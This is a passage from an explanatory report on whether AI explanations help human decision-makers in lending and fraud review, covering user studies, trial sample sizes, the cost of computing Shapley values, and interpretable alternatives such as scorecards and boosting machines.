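Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by asking people for a decision before and after showing them the AI's suggestion. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* with 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI, explanations written as text raised these figures to 77% and 73%. The text made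 them more likely to follow the AI but hardly helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation did not follow the instruction. In all of those cases the AI had agreed with the person's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. A study of mostly easy cases may therefore be a poor test of an explanation, because few participants will have read it.

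Making explanations more persuasive doesn't solve this problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade.

### The Feedzai and University of Porto audit

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, tested eight versions of Shapley values with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of consumer credit, income and maternal health.

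Participants saw the model's score and the data for each case. In every condition except the control, they also saw short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high" and a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values. They decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear. The layout stayed the same, so the explanations differed only in what the method used to replace an absent input.

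The table gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and a ratio above 1 means better odds. For accuracy and confidence, the ratios compare each explanation with no explanation, while for clarity they compare it with the average explanation. Bold marks ratios that differ from 1 at the 5% level.

| Version | What replaces an absent input | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
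|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | **0.57** |
| Mean baseline | The average value | 1.05 | **1.49** | 1.17 |
| Uniform | A random value from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | **0.79** |
| Marginal | Values taken together from a random past case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | A value drawn separately for each input | 1.19 | 1.20 | **1.52** |
| Conditional | Values from past cases similar to this one | 0.99 | **1.58** | 1.23 |
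| Counterfactual | Values from altered cases with a different result | 1.02 | **1.55** | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from past cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | **1.30** | **0.68** |

No version measurably improved accuracy, and four of the eight accuracy ratios are above 1 and four are below. But all eight confidence ratios are above 1. If people made half of their decisions with strong confidence without an explanation, a ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a serious risk of over-reliance. They infer the risk from the gap between confidence and accuracy, not from a count of the wrong scores that people accepted.

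The accuracy results are also less precise than they look. For the joint-marginal version, the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy with one could be between 65% and 80%. The audit gives a lender no reason to expect better decisions from Shapley charts, but it can't rule out a useful gain from a particular version.

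Computed metrics did not predict how people would judge an explanation. The filtered conditional version had the best insertion score (0.95) and concentrated on the fewest inputs, but participants found it confusing. They found the joint-marginal version clearest, though it tied for the worst insertion score (0.75). Across individual cases, none of the standard metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer inputs were associated with lower confidence. A lender still needs these metrics to check that an explanation matches the model, but a vendor can't use them as evidence that the explanation helps people.

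The loan specification also compares applicants only with people who have particular scores, in this case those the lender only just approved, so the filtered conditional result is relevant to it. That comparison suits a refusal notice, but participants found charts based on a similar comparison hard to follow. The participants were reviewing other people's cases, so the lender should test its notice on applicants to find out whether they have the same difficulty.

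### How correct an explanation has to be

If faithfulness scores don't predict clarity, a lender might wonder whether small errors in an explanation matter to its readers. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether an AI would label each A or B. The label depended on one short stretch of the line, which contained a peak for A and a valley for B. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made that stretch hard to find without help, so a heat map highlighted it.

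The researchers showed one group a heat map that covered exactly the right stretch. They shifted it sideways for the other groups, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy | People who could state the rule |
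|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell clearly between 85% and 70% correctness and then levelled off close to guessing. This suggests a threshold below which the explanation is almost useless. Baer and colleagues couldn't locate the threshold, because the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. They had decided in advance that a loss of 10 points would matter, and the data neither established a loss nor ruled out one of that size. Scores in the fully correct group varied more than the researchers had planned for, which made the estimate less precise.

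The average scores hide large differences between participants. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants scored at least 80%, while many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of the 23 high scorers could say what the AI was looking for. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. An entirely correct explanation can therefore fail to help about half of the people who read it.

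This experiment also gives the clearest evidence against relying on self-reports. When explanations were 70% correct, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and when explanations were 55% correct, 37% agreed. Yet each group as a whole performed barely better than guessing. Ratings correlated somewhat with performance when the explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly did not when they weren't. A lender would therefore learn least from a survey when explanations are flawed, which is when it most needs to detect a problem.

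This control required an artificial task. The AI model was simulated and always right, and the only error in an explanation was a highlight in slightly the wrong place. The 85% in this study is a share of overlap, so a lender can't turn it into a minimum score on a metric such as comprehensiveness. Every group saw some explanation, so the study can't show whether the worst heat maps misled people or just didn't help them. The participants also had no knowledge of their own to rely on, whereas an experienced loan officer might notice that a stated reason makes no sense.

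### What the meta-analyses find

Experiments on explanations disagree so often that a vendor can find one to support almost any claim. The best recent summary, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combines 33 studies from 27 articles. It measures effects in standard deviations so that readers can compare results from different tasks.

People who were given an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Most of that gain came from the prediction. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, also having the explanation added only 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of accuracy between people is 10 percentage points, that is a gain of about 0.9 points.

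Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The added effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with the lowest. The effects of feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals did not differ reliably, so a lender can't solve the problem just by choosing a different type of explanation. The analysis covers only classification tasks and leaves out experiments in which the same person worked both with and without explanations.

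Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, used a higher standard. They compared people working with AI against either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. Across 74 studies, the combination did worse on average, and explanations did not change that.

A lender could also combine its loan officers' judgements with the model's without explaining anything. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained advice with a procedure that combines independent judgements by people and the AI. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. With expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain advice, while the procedure raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. It did worse at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people's own judgements were right only 51.1% of the time and so added little. Experienced loan officers are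 probably more like the dermatologists, so having them judge a file before they see the model's score is worth trying.

### Information the person lacks

Explanations can help a lot on some tasks even when their average effect is near zero. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to identify these tasks in advance. They point out that software computes an explanation from the case data and the model's prediction, so a perfect reasoner who already had both would learn nothing from it. It can help a real person only by supplying or drawing out information the person hasn't already used.

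They turn this into three quantities:

$$\Delta_{\text{theoretic}} = R_X - R_\varnothing, \qquad \Delta_{\text{complementary}} = R_X - R_{A^H}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{behavioural}} = B - B_{\neg E}$$

Here $R_X$ is the best average score anyone could get from the case data, and $R_\varnothing$ is the best score without looking at individual cases. $R_{A^H}$ is the best score anyone could get from knowing only what people decide without the explanation. $B$ is the score people actually get with the explanation, and $B_{\neg E}$ is the score they actually get without it.

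Suppose 20 of every 100 refusals are wrong. An officer who upheld all of them would be right 80% of the time. If the files contain enough information to be right 95% of the time, the theoretic value is 15 percentage points. But if officers already reach 93% unaided, the complementary value is at most 2 points, and no explanation, however faithful, can add more than that.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in this way. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive, which most readers can do without help. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 points compared with showing the prediction alone, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

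This fits the theory, except that highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so much of the gain probably had another cause. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had helped in earlier studies only where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the person and AI together. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their score. That kind of gain would be of little use to a lender, which doesn't employ reviewers to agree with the model.

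Some positive results seem to involve information that people lacked. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), four of the five groups received advice from AIs that were right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. These groups' final accuracy ranged from 67% to 78%, and it was higher when the confidence figures were more informative. People can't tell from a case alone how reliable the AI is on it, so the confidence figures gave them new information. For the same reason, a loan officer may gain more from a warning that an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data than from a chart of Shapley values.

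*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness made parole decisions fairer in an experiment with 48 people. The explanations may have helped because someone who judges one case at a time can't easily see how their decisions treat different groups. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that people performed better with explanations.

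People may also need practice to learn when an explanation signals a mistake. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although the interval for that figure included zero. No study had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Feedback is still a promising idea, but it is hard for a lender to provide, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

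### A trial with loan officers

Any trial faces the same gap in knowledge, because the lender needs cases where it knows the right decision. One solution is to plant mistakes in old refusals that the lender has carefully checked. It alters some of the records so that the refusal rests on an error that officers can find from the documents, such as a repaid loan still listed as a debt. Officers should overrule those refusals and uphold the others. The trial uses a copy of the system, so no applicant is affected.

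The lender assigns officers at random to two groups. Both see the application, the documents and the model's refusal, and one also sees the explanation. Every file should appear equally often in each group, so that neither gets more of the difficult ones. The main measure is the share of correct decisions, and the lender should record this choice before the test starts. Given the results for random highlights, a third group shown randomly chosen reasons would show whether any gain comes from the content of the explanation.

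The number of independent decisions needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracy without and with the explanation. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a rise from 70% to 75%, the lender needs

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

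However, decisions by the same officer are not independent, because some officers are better than others. If each officer makes *m* decisions and the correlation between decisions by the same officer is *ρ*, the lender needs to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 decisions per officer and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so the required sample size roughly doubles.

| Rise in accuracy to detect | Independent decisions per arm | Decisions per arm at 50 per officer | Officers per arm |
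|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 75% | 1,250 | 2,475 | 50 |
| 70% to 80% | 291 | 576 | 12 |
| 70% to 85% | 118 | 234 | 5 |

Doubling the work to 100 files per officer reduces the number of officers needed in the first row only from 50 per arm to 38. If the correlation were 0.05 instead of 0.02, the lender would need 87 officers per arm at 50 files each. The estimate in the last row is optimistic because, with five officers per arm, one unusually good officer could decide the result.

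Even a five-point rise is far larger than the average study finds. Detecting a one-point rise, from 70% to 71%, would take nearly 33,000 independent decisions per condition. The Feedzai and Porto audit had about 415 reviews per condition, if they were evenly split, which is why its accuracy results were imprecise.

Over-reliance is even harder to measure, because only the files with planted mistakes count towards it. Planting mistakes in more files helps, but officers who keep finding mistakes will start to look for them. The trial can then show whether explanations make a difference, but not how many wrong refusals officers would catch in ordinary work.

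The lender needs fewer officers if each one works both with and without explanations, as in the audit. But officers may learn from the explanations what to look for and apply it to the files without them. The lender could instead show the prediction first, record the officer's decision, and then show the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used this design and found no benefit from showing the explanation. When the AI was wrong, people were right 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62%. But people may be slower to change an answer they have already given, so this design could understate the effect of an explanation shown from the start.

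### What a small organisation can learn from less

A lender with five loan officers can't run the full trial. If each officer reviewed 40 files, half of them with explanations, the difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A trial that size could reveal a very large loss, but it couldn't distinguish a five-point gain from a five-point loss.

Guo and colleagues recommend a pilot without explanations to find out what people miss, and the lender can run this simpler test with the same officers. If the officers catch nearly every planted mistake unaided, explanations can't improve their accuracy much. If they keep missing the same kind, such as repaid debts, the lender knows what an explanation should draw attention to, though a simple checklist might work just as well.

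A few readers are also enough to find faults in a refusal notice. Some readers of the notice in the loan specification may take "we would have approved this loan" as a promise about their next application. The lender can show the notice to ten people outside the company and ask each what they would do next, and whether approval would then be certain. If one reader in five misunderstands, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will. The lender should ask these questions rather than whether the notice is clear, because a reader who has misunderstood it may well say that it is.

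A small lender has to rely on larger trials by others for evidence on how explanations affect decisions. It can ask the vendor whether the trial included a group that saw the prediction but no explanation, how many people took part, and how often they accepted the model's mistakes. If the vendor has only satisfaction scores, the lender should assume that the explanations do not improve decisions. It may still need the explanations for its refusal notices, but it shouldn't cut back other checks on the model just because an officer now sees an explanation.

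## Producing explanations at scale and choosing models that are easier to explain

A lender has to run its chosen explanation method on every case for which it must give a reason. Depending on the method and the model, a million explanations can take anywhere from less than a minute on one processor core to a full day on two dozen cores. The lender can avoid most of this work by choosing a model whose workings serve as the explanation, though that model may be somewhat less accurate.

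### Why exact Shapley values are expensive

When software calculates a Shapley value, each input either keeps its real value or takes the reference value, so a model with *d* inputs has 2^*d* possible combinations. The formula uses all of these combinations because it compares the score with and without each input for every group of the other inputs. With 30 inputs and 10 microseconds per prediction, the calculation takes three hours for one applicant and one reference. Averaging over 100 reference applicants takes about 12 days.

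No shortcut is guaranteed to be exact when the lender can only query the model. The model might add 10 points only when 17 particular inputs all have their real values, and software that skipped that combination would miss the effect.

### Estimating from a sample

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, tries only some of the combinations. It records the model's score for each one and looks for the attributions *φ* that come closest to adding up to those scores:

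$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

As before, *v(S)* is the score when only the inputs in *S* keep their real values. The attributions must also add up to the full difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. If every combination is included, the results are exactly the Shapley values. The weight *w* is largest for very small and very large groups. With ten inputs, a group of one counts 70 times as much as a group of five.

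Suppose the software tries 2,048 combinations and averages each over 100 reference applicants. Each explanation then requires 204,800 predictions, which take about 2 seconds at 10 microseconds each. Explaining a million decisions a day would keep about 24 cores running continuously, which would cost about $28 a day at 5 cents per core-hour. A lender with 1,000 refusals a day needs only 34 minutes on one core, so many organisations can afford the slow method. But if each prediction takes 10 milliseconds, a single explanation takes 34 minutes.

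The error also depends on the number of samples. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of a trained explanation model on three datasets with between 12 and 96 inputs. Pairing each sampled group of inputs with the inputs it left out reduced this to between 250 and 1,000.

Errors can be much larger on other data. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compared KernelSHAP with a near-exact calculation on four collections of text. The typical error ranged from 10% to 43% of a text's largest attribution. In the loan example, an error of 20% of the largest attribution would be half a point, as large as the gap between high debt and missed payments.

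### Exact values for decision trees

Many lenders and fraud teams use models that add up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the inputs and ends at a "leaf" that holds a number. An input can affect whether a case reaches a leaf only if one of the tests on the path to that leaf uses it, so most of the 2^*d* combinations are repetitions for that leaf.

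TreeSHAP, described in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), calculates exact Shapley values by sending all the combinations of inputs down each tree at once and recording what proportion of them reaches each leaf. It keeps a separate record for each size of combination, because the Shapley formula weights combinations by size. The running time is of order *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the largest number of leaves in a tree and *D* the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, *TLD*² is about 230,000, however many inputs the model has.

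The reduction in computing time is large even for modest datasets. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimated that using sampling to explain predictions for 10,745 hospital visits, each with 333 inputs, would have taken almost two days of processor time, and that measuring how pairs of inputs interact would have taken more than three years.

Large models can still be slow to explain. In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) replaced part of the calculation with a weighted sum over eight fixed points, which makes tree depth matter much less. The time to explain 1,000 cases for a model of 1,000 trees, each with about 3,700 leaves, fell from 29 seconds to 7.7. A small model trained on the same data took about 0.003 seconds with either method. They have merged the new code into XGBoost, a widely used library for tree models.

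The loan specification requires a comparison with applicants who only just passed, which the fastest versions of TreeSHAP can't make. They fill in absent inputs using counts of how many training cases took each branch, rather than values from a chosen reference group. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce different explanations for two trees that always give the same output. The lender therefore needs the version that accepts a reference dataset.

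SHAP explanations that use reference rows used to take far longer to compute, because the software compared every case with every reference row. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, avoid this by first counting how many reference rows share the same answers to a tree's questions. Their program, WOODELF, explained 472,432 card transactions against 118,108 reference rows in 12 seconds on an ordinary processor. They estimated that the standard SHAP package would have taken ten days.

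The SHAP package uses only the first 100 rows of a larger reference dataset, without warning the user. If a lender's file lists applications from earliest to latest, the package will use only the 100 earliest. The lender should choose the 100 rows itself or use software without the limit.

### Training a second model to predict the explanation

If a model isn't made of trees, the lender can do most of the computation in advance by training a second model that takes an applicant's data and returns the attributions in one step. Researchers call this amortisation, because it spreads the computation used for training over all later explanations.

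FastSHAP trains the second model without correct explanations, since calculating the thousands needed would take the lender too much computation. At each training step, it picks a case and a random group of inputs, adds up the predicted attributions for the group, and compares the total with the change those inputs make to the original model's score. It then adjusts the second model to reduce the error, using the same weights as KernelSHAP.

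Jethani and colleagues found that FastSHAP explained a model's predictions for 1,000 small photographs in 2.4 seconds, while KernelSHAP took more than seven and a half hours. Training FastSHAP took 11.6 hours, so it would save time overall only after about 1,500 explanations. For an image explainer in *Learn to Rank* (2026), that threshold ranged from about 1,000 to 19,000 explanations, depending on the method it replaced, and was higher still when the explainer refined each answer.

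*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) showed that rough explanations can also serve as training examples, provided their errors average out. Suppose the correct value for missed payments is 2. If half the training examples give 1 and half give 3, the second model will learn 2, though it will need more examples. If every example gives 2.5, the model will learn 2.5 however long it trains. A lender should therefore prefer a noisy method to one that is always wrong in the same direction.

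Another option is a model that produces predictions and attributions together. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) presents one called ShapPFN. On 14 datasets with few inputs, it took an average of 0.06 seconds to explain 50 cases, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. The two methods ranked inputs similarly, with an average correlation of 0.95, but the correlation was only 0.85 on one dataset. The lender would also have to make its decisions with ShapPFN, because the attributions describe only that model.

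Amortisation is not always faster, and its estimates are not always accurate enough. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) was slower than SHAP at explaining a small neural network, but more than ten times faster for a forest of 500 trees. In the Feedzai audit, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that their fast estimates matched KernelSHAP's top input between 53% and 90% of the time, depending on the version of Shapley values.

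A gradient method may be enough for a neural network whose internals the lender can access. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) puts the time to produce a million explanations at about nine hours on a graphics processor (GPU) with SHAP and under two minutes with its own gradient method.

| Route | Basis | Time for a million explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 100 reference rows | The illustration above | 569 hours on one core |
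| TreeSHAP in the SHAP package, using training counts | 151 seconds for 472,432 transactions | 5 minutes on one core |
| WOODELF, 118,108 reference rows | 12 seconds for the same transactions | 25 seconds on one core |
| FastSHAP | 2.4 seconds for 1,000 photographs | 40 minutes on a GPU, plus training |
| AGOP-IxG | Its own estimate | Under 2 minutes on a GPU |

These times come from different models and machines, so only the large differences are informative. They suggest that a lender with a tree model should calculate exact values, and that a lender with another type of model should consider training a second model only if sampling is too slow.

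The refusal notice in the loan specification may not need Shapley values, because it describes which changes would have reversed the decision. With 30 inputs, testing each input alone against one reference applicant takes 30 predictions. Testing every group of up to four inputs takes 31,930 predictions, or about a third of a second. The search can stop at groups of four because, under the specification, harder cases go to a loan officer. Testing against 100 reference applicants takes up to 100 times as long, but many searches will end early because changing one or two inputs is enough to reverse the decision.

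### Explaining fewer cases

Most decisions never need an explanation. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system, tested on simulated data, that detects money laundering in instant payments. It explains only the payments that raise an alert, which were 98 of 2,000 in one test. At that rate, the illustration would need just over one core instead of 24.

Under Regulation B, a US lender can wait to give reasons until a refused applicant asks for them. It could then run the slow method overnight, if it has kept the application data, the model version and the reference. But applicants who never see a reason are less likely to spot an error in their file, so saving a few dollars of computing is a poor justification for waiting.

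A lender can also use two explanation methods. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) recommends a slow, case-by-case method for a few disputed cases and a fast one for a whole list of alarms. The slow method took 178 milliseconds per case and the fast one 0.66. Engineers still need explanations for a random sample of approvals, because explaining only refusals won't show why the model approves people it shouldn't.

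### Caching and a separate explanation service

Organisations can also save work by storing explanations and reusing them, which is called caching. This is safe when two applicants have identical data and the model and reference haven't changed, but riskier when the applicants are only similar.

In the loan example, suppose the lender has stored an explanation for a refused applicant with missed payments and high debt. Clearing either problem would have reversed the refusal. The next applicant has the same two problems and a short history. The two applicants differ in only one input and the lender refuses both, but the stored explanation would be wrong for the second, because clearing the missed payments would still leave a score of 3.5.

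Singh and Roy (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, propose a service that manages this risk. "Edge" devices are small computers that run a model on the spot, such as a factory camera. The device makes the decision and requests the explanation from the separate service, which searches for a stored explanation of a similar case with the same prediction. If the model has changed since that explanation was stored, the service makes 15 slightly altered copies of the new case and checks whether the old explanation still predicts the model's output. Generating a full explanation would take over 1,000 model evaluations.

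The tests covered factory inspection, driving and patient monitoring. The service found a usable stored explanation for 72% of requests. Its average response took 42 milliseconds, compared with 68 for a similar service without stored explanations. It handled 187 requests a second, while a million decisions a day would average only about 12 a second. Its explanations were slightly less faithful, scoring 0.923 against 0.945 for new explanations calculated in the cloud. The 15-copy check caught 95.5% of the stored explanations that a model update had made invalid.

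Separating the explanation service from the model is useful even without caching, because slow explanations can't delay a payment or loan decision. For refusal notices, a lender should reuse explanations only for identical data, or test the reused reason on the new applicant before sending it. The 4.5% of invalid explanations that the check missed might be tolerable on a factory floor, but each one in a refusal notice could mislead an applicant.

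### Detecting when a fast method has degraded

A second model learns from past cases, so its explanations can get worse when the applicants change, even if the lender's own model hasn't. The cheapest warning sign is the gap between the sum of the predicted attributions, $\hat\phi_i$, and the total they should explain:

$$g(x) = v(F) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i}\hat\phi_i(x)$$

Here *v(F)* is the applicant's actual score. FastSHAP can remove the gap by spreading it equally over the inputs, so the lender needs to record the gap before this correction. A growing gap shows that something is wrong, but a wrong explanation can also have a gap of zero. For example, if the second model swapped the values for high debt and short history, they would still add up to 5.5.

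The lender should therefore also rerun the slow method on a random sample of recent cases and count how often the two methods give the same top reason. With 300 cases at 2 seconds each, this takes ten minutes. Suppose the methods agreed 95% of the time when the lender approved the fast one. If the lender sets an alarm for 277 or fewer matches, it would detect a fall to 90% agreement in more than nine out of ten checks. If agreement were still 95%, about 3% of checks would give a false alarm. The lender should check new types of applicant separately, because a failure in a small group hardly affects the overall figure.

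Agreement scores between explanation methods can be meaningless if the cases have too few possible reasons to choose from. Abolfadl trained an explainer that was 241 times faster than the slow method and apparently had a 0.90 overlap with that method's top five reasons. But the typical alert had only one related payment that could serve as a reason, so the two methods had to agree. He reported this as a null result and recommends publishing the number of possible reasons beside any such score.

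Another of his tests shows how the software can end up explaining the wrong model. He converted a tree model to ONNX, a common file format for moving models between programs. The average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, but the number of alerts rose by 12%, because many scores were very close to the threshold. A lender that uses a converted copy for its explanations should check that the copy makes the same decisions as the live model.

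### Models that need no separate explanation

An interpretable model removes the need for most of this. The oldest kind in lending is the scorecard, which gives points for each answer and compares the total with a threshold. For the loan example, a scorecard could give 2 points for high debt and 1 each for missed payments and a short history, and refuse at 3 points or more. It makes the same decision as the original model for all eight kinds of applicant, even though it has no interaction term. But the two models would not be interchangeable if the lender also used the score to set interest rates.

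A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input, so risk can rise steeply at one level of debt and stay flat at another. Some versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs:

$$s(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_i$ can be plotted as a curve, and each $f_{ij}$ can be shown as a table or heat map for a pair of inputs in the chosen list *P*. If the model has no pair terms, an input's Shapley value is the height of its curve at this applicant's value minus the curve's average height across the reference applicants, so the software can compute it without sampling.

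An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves from small decision trees. Training starts from a constant prediction. The software fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only the first input, and adds a small fraction of the result to that input's curve. It does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, then repeats the cycle thousands of times. When several inputs share a pattern, these small steps keep it from being attributed entirely to whichever input comes first. Afterwards, the software adds up each input's trees into a single curve. It then looks for the pairs of inputs that would reduce the remaining errors most, and trains a term for each pair.

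In the loan example, if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the first stage would produce the formula 2M + 2.5D + H − 0.5. Every score would be off by half a point, and whether it was too high or too low would depend only on debt and history. The second stage would find that pair and recover the original scores exactly.

An EBM can still be hard to read if it has hundreds of curves. When two inputs are closely correlated, retraining can also shift some of one input's contribution to the other. The lender still has to choose a reference and test its notices on readers.

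### Rudin's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are. She also argues that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones on data with meaningful inputs, such as credit records. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one is likely to be simple.

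The first argument is strong against methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one, but weaker against a limited claim that the lender can check. For example, "If your debt had been low, we would have approved this loan" can be completely true even though it leaves out most of the model. Abolfadl takes a narrower position than Rudin, arguing that anyone who uses post-hoc explanations should measure and publish how far they depart from the model.

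Lundberg and colleagues instead reply that a simple model can itself mislead. They simulated deaths that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model gave more weight to irrelevant inputs, though up to a point it still predicted as well as boosted trees. Someone reading its coefficients would have drawn false conclusions about the causes of death. This is a good argument against fitting linear models to curved relationships, but a much weaker one against GAMs, which can fit the curve.

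People may also fail to benefit from a model they can read. In *Manipulating and measuring model interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes. This result doesn't undermine Rudin's argument, which is about whether the explanation is true, but a lender shouldn't expect a scorecard to make its loan officers more alert to mistakes.

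### How much accuracy a simpler model costs

The answer depends heavily on which simple model the lender tries. Sena and Azevedo compared several types of model on 45 tabular datasets using ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Average of 45 datasets | German credit data |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.714 | 0.738 |
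| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| TabPFN v2 (a neural network pretrained on artificial tables) | 0.872 | 0.810 |
| ShapPFN | 0.848 | 0.822 |

A single decision tree did much worse than the other models. ShapPFN, which has built-in attributions, did as well on average as an otherwise identical network without them. But ShapPFN isn't interpretable in Rudin's sense, because each input's contribution depends on all the other inputs in ways nobody can follow.

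The comparison leaves out scorecards, GAMs and boosting machines, which are the more serious candidates for a lender. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin's claim about accuracy therefore looks right for many tabular problems, though an average over datasets can't guarantee that it holds for a particular lender.

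An accuracy score can also exaggerate the value of a complex model. In Abolfadl's simulation, a neural network that used the connections between accounts scored 32 times higher than boosted trees on a measure of ranking. But with a limit of 200 alerts a day, both models caught 40 of the 44 confirmed cases, and the network's expected cost was only about 2% lower. Another model ranked cases almost three times as well as the boosted trees, but its expected cost at that limit was 2.6 times as high.

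A lender should train an explainable boosting machine or a scorecard alongside its complex model and compare them on recent applications at the threshold it will use. It can count the extra defaults and wrongly refused applicants, estimate what they would cost, and compare that with the cost of producing and checking post-hoc explanations. If the difference is small or uncertain, the interpretable model is the better choice for loan refusals. Fraud detection is harder because the evidence may lie in a chain of payments between accounts, and a simple model can use that chain only if someone first turns it into an input.

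## Judging what language models and agents say about their own decisions

Many organisations now buy language models, which read documents and write text, and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. An employer might use a language model to read job applications and recommend whether to interview each applicant. A recruiter or a rejected applicant may ask why, as a refused borrower might, but the methods that explain credit scores are hard to use on language models.

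### Why feature attribution works poorly on long text

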